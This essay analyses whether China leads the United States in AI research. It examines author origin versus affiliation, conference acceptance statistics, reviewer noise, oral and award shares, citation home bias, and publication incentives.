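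Many false claims about Chinese papers come from treating figures for where authors studied as figures for where they work. In Carnegie China's data, 57% of the authors studied in China and 41% work there. About 39% did both. The other 18% who studied in China work abroad, mostly in the United States, so they count toward China's share by origin but not by affiliation.

凤凰网 headlined its summary of the Carnegie findings with the claim that six in ten of the world's AI elite come from China and that the strongest papers all do too. The first half is roughly right if "come from" refers to where researchers earned their first degrees. Nothing in the article supports the second half. The article discusses only one paper at any length, ResNet, and none of its statistics rank papers by strength.

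City AM reported that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS 2025 "began their careers in China", a loose description of earning an undergraduate degree there. It also wrote that around 37% of the world's top AI researchers are now based in China. The Economist gave the same percentage for papers with a first author in China, so City AM probably misreported a share of papers as a share of researchers.

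A Chinese-American who grew up in California and studied at Berkeley is classified as American in both the talent studies and the paper counts. Some readers add the categories together, which combines places of work with ancestry. One social media user quoted by the South China Morning Post proposed, partly in jest, calling AI research "basically a Chinese racket" after counting Hong Kong and Singapore as mostly Chinese and adding the Chinese-American researchers in the United States.

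Even a correct share of authors can't be read as a share of papers. Suppose every paper had four authors and 57% of all authors had studied in China. If the Chinese-trained authors wrote only with one another, 57% of papers would have at least one of them. If they were spread across papers at random, about 97% would. The true figure lies in between, and the talent studies don't report it.

### Counting people instead of papers

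Like any count of authors, Carnegie China's favours countries whose papers have long author lists. It probably counts each person once, however many papers they have, since its total of 25,677 authors is lower than Paper Copilot's 26,167 entries for the eight largest countries alone, even though Paper Copilot covers slightly fewer papers. A professor with twenty papers would then count the same as a student with one, which would raise the share of countries where many authors are students. Nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with about 30% in the West, according to City AM.

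Both effects could inflate China's lead among NeurIPS authors, but there is little sign that they did in 2025. China leads the United States by 1.19 to 1 both in the unrounded shares published by The Information and in The Economist's first-author count. The ratios could match partly by chance, because gaps in the OpenReview histories may have offset the effect of larger Chinese teams.

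## Whether a larger share means better research

The argument for treating a country's share of papers as a measure of quality is that papers must pass peer review. To decide on 13,763 submissions for its 2026 conference, ICLR collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people, who were not supposed to know who had written the papers. Chinese and US papers go through the same review, and most submissions are rejected. On this view, a rising Chinese share means that China is doing more of the research that is good enough to be accepted.

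*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) calls acceptance at ICLR a strong signal of quality because the acceptance rate stayed between 30% and 40% from 2017 to 2025, while submissions grew more than 17-fold. But if the average submission gets worse and the organisers still accept a third of them, weaker papers get in. The latest figures are a little more reassuring, because the acceptance rate fell from 32% in 2025 to 27% in 2026 as submissions rose from 11,603 to 19,525, according to ICLR.

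The standard for acceptance also varies by subject. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) sorted ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 into 146 topics and compared those with high and low acceptance rates. Among papers with a borderline average score of about 5.5, the acceptance rate was 21 percentage points higher in the high-acceptance topics. China and the United States specialise in different subjects, so this could raise or lower China's share without any difference in quality. The paper doesn't compare countries, so the direction of the effect is unknown.

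Anonymity is also imperfect, because many authors post their papers online before the review ends and reviewers can look them up. In November 2025 ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview had exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, and that people had already used it to collect the data. The organisers assigned new area chairs, and OpenReview restored the reviews to an earlier state.

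If names or tastes influence decisions, Chinese authors are more likely to lose out. *How international are international computing conferences?* (2026) compared programme committees with accepted papers at computer systems conferences from 2020 to 2024. North Americans had a larger share of committee seats than of papers at nearly every conference, and Asians had a smaller share. CVPR 2026 had a similar imbalance, with more area chairs from the United States than from China but more authors from China.

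### Submissions and acceptance rates

A common objection is that China gets more papers accepted because it submits more. The arithmetic is simple:

share of a country = (its submissions × its acceptance rate) ÷ (the same product, summed over all countries)

In the invented example below, a country quadruples its submissions while the rest of the world increases its own by half.

| | Country's submissions | Its acceptance rate | Rest of world's submissions | Their acceptance rate | Country's share of accepted papers |
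|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2,000 | 25% | 8,000 | 25% | 20% |
| After, same rate | 8,000 | 25% | 12,000 | 25% | 40% |
| After, lower rate | 8,000 | 20% | 12,000 | 25% | 35% |

The country's share doubles even though its acceptance rate stays the same, and it would still rise by 15 points if the rate fell to 20%. A rising share is therefore not evidence that a country's average paper has improved.

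Acceptance rates by country are available for AAAI, a large conference that covers all of AI. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) gives 268 accepted papers for the United States and 265 for China at AAAI 2018. The American acceptance rate was 29% and the Chinese rate 21%, so China must have submitted about 1,260 papers, over a third more than the roughly 920 from the United States. A year later China led in both submitted and accepted papers. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) lists the five countries with the highest acceptance rates, including the United States at 20%. China isn't among them, so its rate was presumably again below the American one.

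These figures support the objection only for the average submission. They don't show that the accepted papers were worse. In the second row of the table, the country has 2,000 accepted papers instead of 500, and all 2,000 passed review. The number of accepted papers is the right measure of how much good research a country produces, while the acceptance rate is needed to judge how good its typical researcher is.

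AAAI's figures are also old and may not apply to the other four conferences. AAAI now receives far more submissions from China than it did then. For the 2026 conference, about 20,000 of its nearly 29,000 main-track submissions came from China (AAAI, 2026). That is roughly 69%, compared with about 40% in 2018.

Some organisers have begun to limit submissions. For its 2027 conference, ICLR allows each author to submit at most 20 papers, and "new authors" only one. The one-paper limit could reduce Chinese submissions more than American ones, because a larger proportion of China's researchers are still students. If China's share of accepted papers then held steady, that would suggest that the submissions it prevented were mostly weak.

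### Random errors in reviewing

Reviewers often disagree about which papers to accept. In 2021 Alina Beygelzimer and the other NeurIPS programme chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of these papers. The chairs estimated that about half of the accepted papers would have been different if they had run the review process again.

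Errors on individual papers mostly cancel out across thousands of them, so they do little damage to statistics based on acceptances. If a paper has a probability *p* of being accepted, two committees will disagree about it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This probability averaged 0.23 in the experiment, so *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single decision, averages 0.115. Suppose China submitted about 8,000 of the 21,575 main-track papers at NeurIPS 2025, or 37%, in line with its share of first authors. The variance of its number of accepted papers would be about 920, and the standard deviation about 30 papers.

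The same method implies that rerunning the review would typically move China's share by about half a percentage point, and that the gap between China and the United States would have a standard deviation of about 40 papers. China's first-author lead that year was 342 papers, over eight times that standard deviation, so luck can't explain it. But luck could easily explain the 0.2-point gap between the two countries under fractional counting at ICLR 2026.

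Random errors in reviewing can still pull a country's share of accepted papers toward its share of submissions. If a country submitted 50% of the papers but wrote only 40% of the best ones, and reviewers filled half the programme on merit and half by lottery, the country would get 45% of the places. The real distortion is smaller, because committees disagree mainly about borderline papers and tend to agree on rejecting the worst. But if Chinese papers have a lower acceptance rate at NeurIPS, as they did at AAAI, random errors probably raise China's share somewhat.

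### Orals and awards

A stricter test counts only the papers that the organisers rated most highly. At ICLR 2026, about 4% of accepted papers became orals. AI World found that American institutions had about 40% of the affiliations on orals and Chinese institutions about 30%, the reverse of their shares on posters.

BestHub's *ICLR 2026 by the Numbers* bases these percentages on totals of 222 for the United States, 158 for China, 85 for Europe and 84 for other regions. The totals add up to more than the conference's 224 orals because they count institution credits, not papers. Combined with SuanNi's figures for the whole conference, they imply that about 5.9% of American credits and 3.2% of Chinese credits came from orals. With 224 papers, chance could plausibly move a country's share by about six points either way. The differences here are ten points or more, so they are very probably not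 due to chance.

The share of papers chosen as orals also varies widely among Chinese institutions. Tsinghua had 19 orals among its 331 papers, or 5.7%, which is close to the American average, and more orals than any other institution in the world. ByteDance had 13 among 124, according to SuanNi, and Alibaba had 6 among 137. Many other Chinese institutions must have had very few.

It is harder to say how much of the gap reflects quality. Choosing an oral takes more judgement than accepting a poster, since the organisers also consider how interesting the talk will be to a broad audience. A careful improvement to an existing method may deserve acceptance but not make an interesting talk. If Chinese groups write more papers of that kind, they will have fewer orals even if the work is sound. The preferences of the senior researchers who recommend papers could also affect the gap.

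The gap was much wider in 2018. MacroPolo found that 10 of the 113 authors with oral papers at NeurIPS that year, about 9%, were of Chinese origin, and that all ten worked at American institutions or were about to join one. Among authors with other papers, about a quarter were of Chinese origin, and a third of those worked at Chinese institutions. So roughly 8% of authors with other papers worked at Chinese institutions, and apparently none of those with oral papers did.

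The 9% counts people by origin and the 30% for ICLR 2026 counts affiliations, so the two aren't directly comparable. The closest 2018 equivalent to the 30% is the 0% of oral authors at Chinese institutions. That comparison is also loose, because the conferences differ and MacroPolo counted Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as American. Even if all ten authors of Chinese origin had worked in Beijing, though, China would have had only 9% of the oral authors in 2018. Chinese institutions' share of the most highly rated papers has clearly grown a great deal.

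Awards give mixed evidence. None of the three papers honoured at ICLR 2026 came from a Chinese institution. According to AI World, two came from the United States (one from Microsoft and Salesforce, the other from New York University and the Flatiron Institute) and the third from a German and Swiss collaboration. At NeurIPS 2025, a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers, Nikkei Asia reports, and a Tsinghua group was among the runners-up. None of the six outstanding main-track papers at ICML 2025 came from China.

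At CVPR 2026, the best paper came from Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned. The best student paper, on generating three-dimensional objects, came from researchers at Tsinghua, the University of Science and Technology of China and Microsoft.

These numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. A country that wrote 30% of the strongest candidate papers would win none of ICLR's three awards about a third of the time.

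### The most-cited papers

Citations reflect the opinions of many more people than a review committee does, and they accumulate after publication. Stanford HAI's AI Index lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, from journals as well as conferences. The United States had 64 of them in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China went from 33 to 41. Hong Kong, which the list counts separately, had 15 in 2024, and Australia had 14.

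The list uses whole counting by country, so a paper by authors in Shenzhen and Hong Kong is included in both China's 41 and Hong Kong's 15. The ten countries and territories shown for 2024 have 155 credits between them. The combined total for China and Hong Kong could be anywhere from 41, if all of Hong Kong's papers also have mainland authors, to 56, if none do. Together they lead the United States, which has 46, only if at least six of Hong Kong's 15 papers have no mainland author, and this can't be determined from the published totals.

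China's 41 papers in the top 100 also come from a much larger total number of publications. Based on each country's share of all AI publications in 2024, an American paper was about 2.7 times as likely as a Chinese one to be in the top 100, but this ratio is uncertain because many papers have no known country. The 2024 ranking may also change, because some recent papers have had little time to collect citations.

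A deeper problem is that researchers cite their compatriots more than foreigners do. In *One Venue, Two Conferences*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022) traced the references in NeurIPS papers from 2012 to 2021. They excluded multinational companies and papers with authors in more than one region, which left 1,792 papers from China, the United States and Europe.

| Papers doing the citing | Citations to Chinese work | Citations to American work |
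|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 21% | 34% |
| American | 9% | 41% |

Chinese papers made up 34% of the dataset but received only 9% of American citations. That alone doesn't prove bias, because papers often cite older work, and less of the older work is Chinese. Comparing Chinese and American authors' citations is more informative, since both groups had the same literature to choose from. Chinese authors gave Chinese work more than twice the share of their citations that American authors did.

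Some of this comes from differences in research topics. Zhao and colleagues mention software that tracks many people through a video, an active field in China that many North American researchers avoid because of concerns about surveillance. Some of it is probably habit or prejudice. Zhao and colleagues also describe a prominent professor who used Twitter to advise students to skip talks by Chinese authors.

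The researchers had to discard 43% of the NeurIPS papers because AMiner, a Chinese database, had no information on their authors. Chinese papers are therefore probably over-represented in the sample. This makes the 34% an unreliable measure of China's presence at NeurIPS, but it has less effect on the comparison between the rows.

Because of home bias, the number of papers a country publishes can affect how often its work is cited. Suppose the percentages in the table stay fixed and every paper has the same number of references. If China and the United States each write half of the citing papers, Chinese work receives 15% of the citations. If China writes 70% of them, Chinese work receives 17.4%, a rise of about a sixth, even though its papers are no better. China publishes far more AI papers than the United States, so home bias may now favour China in worldwide citation counts such as the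 AI Index's.

One remedy would be to count only citations from countries other than China and the US, most obviously those in Europe. European authors cite American work much more than Chinese work, but they also have closer ties to American researchers, so their citations are not a neutral measure.

### Incentives and unpublished research

Paper counts include only what researchers choose to publish, and the incentives to publish differ between the two countries. Many Chinese universities consider a list of recommended conferences from the China Computer Federation, a professional society, when deciding on promotions and graduation. The 2022 edition put NeurIPS, ICML, CVPR and AAAI in the top class but did not list ICLR.

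The list probably leads Chinese researchers to write more papers and influences where they submit some of them, but it can't explain the pattern across conferences. If it were the main reason for China's high shares, China should have done better at ICML than at ICLR. But in Paper Copilot's data for 2025, the United States was slightly ahead at ICML, while the two countries were level in submissions to ICLR. The very large number of Chinese submissions to AAAI fits the incentive explanation better.

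The leading US AI companies have become more secretive. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as the size or training data of several of their largest models. Research that could help a competitor may never reach a conference. To cancel China's first-author lead at NeurIPS 2025, American companies would have had to withhold at least 342 papers good enough for acceptance, nearly as many as the 390 with a Tsinghua author. That would be a large number, though perhaps not impossible for companies that employ thousands of researchers.

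The AI Index figures give some support to the idea that companies are withdrawing. Industry had 17 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only 6 in 2024. But Google alone was on 7 of the 2024 papers, so the 6 must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities. Part of the fall could be because company researchers now collaborate more with universities. The figures also cover companies in every country.

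Alibaba and ByteDance, which both develop leading models, had 261 institution credits between them at ICLR 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot describe their main models chiefly in technical reports posted online. These reports are often detailed, so the research is public, unlike work that an American company keeps secret, but it doesn't count toward China's share of conference papers.

The two countries' research can also be compared by the AI models they produce. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China, using a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. In April 2026 AI World described two new Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4, as impressive for models with freely downloadable weights.

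Building such models takes chips and money. In Huxiu's *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (2026), the economist 席春迎 accepts that China's rise in NeurIPS first authors is real but denies that it amounts to an overall lead in AI, partly because the United States has better chips and deeper capital markets. China still produced thirty notable models in a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its research is mostly quantity rather than quality. The models are weaker evidence about the quality of China's thousands of conference papers, because most of those papers come from universities, while companies build nearly all notable models.
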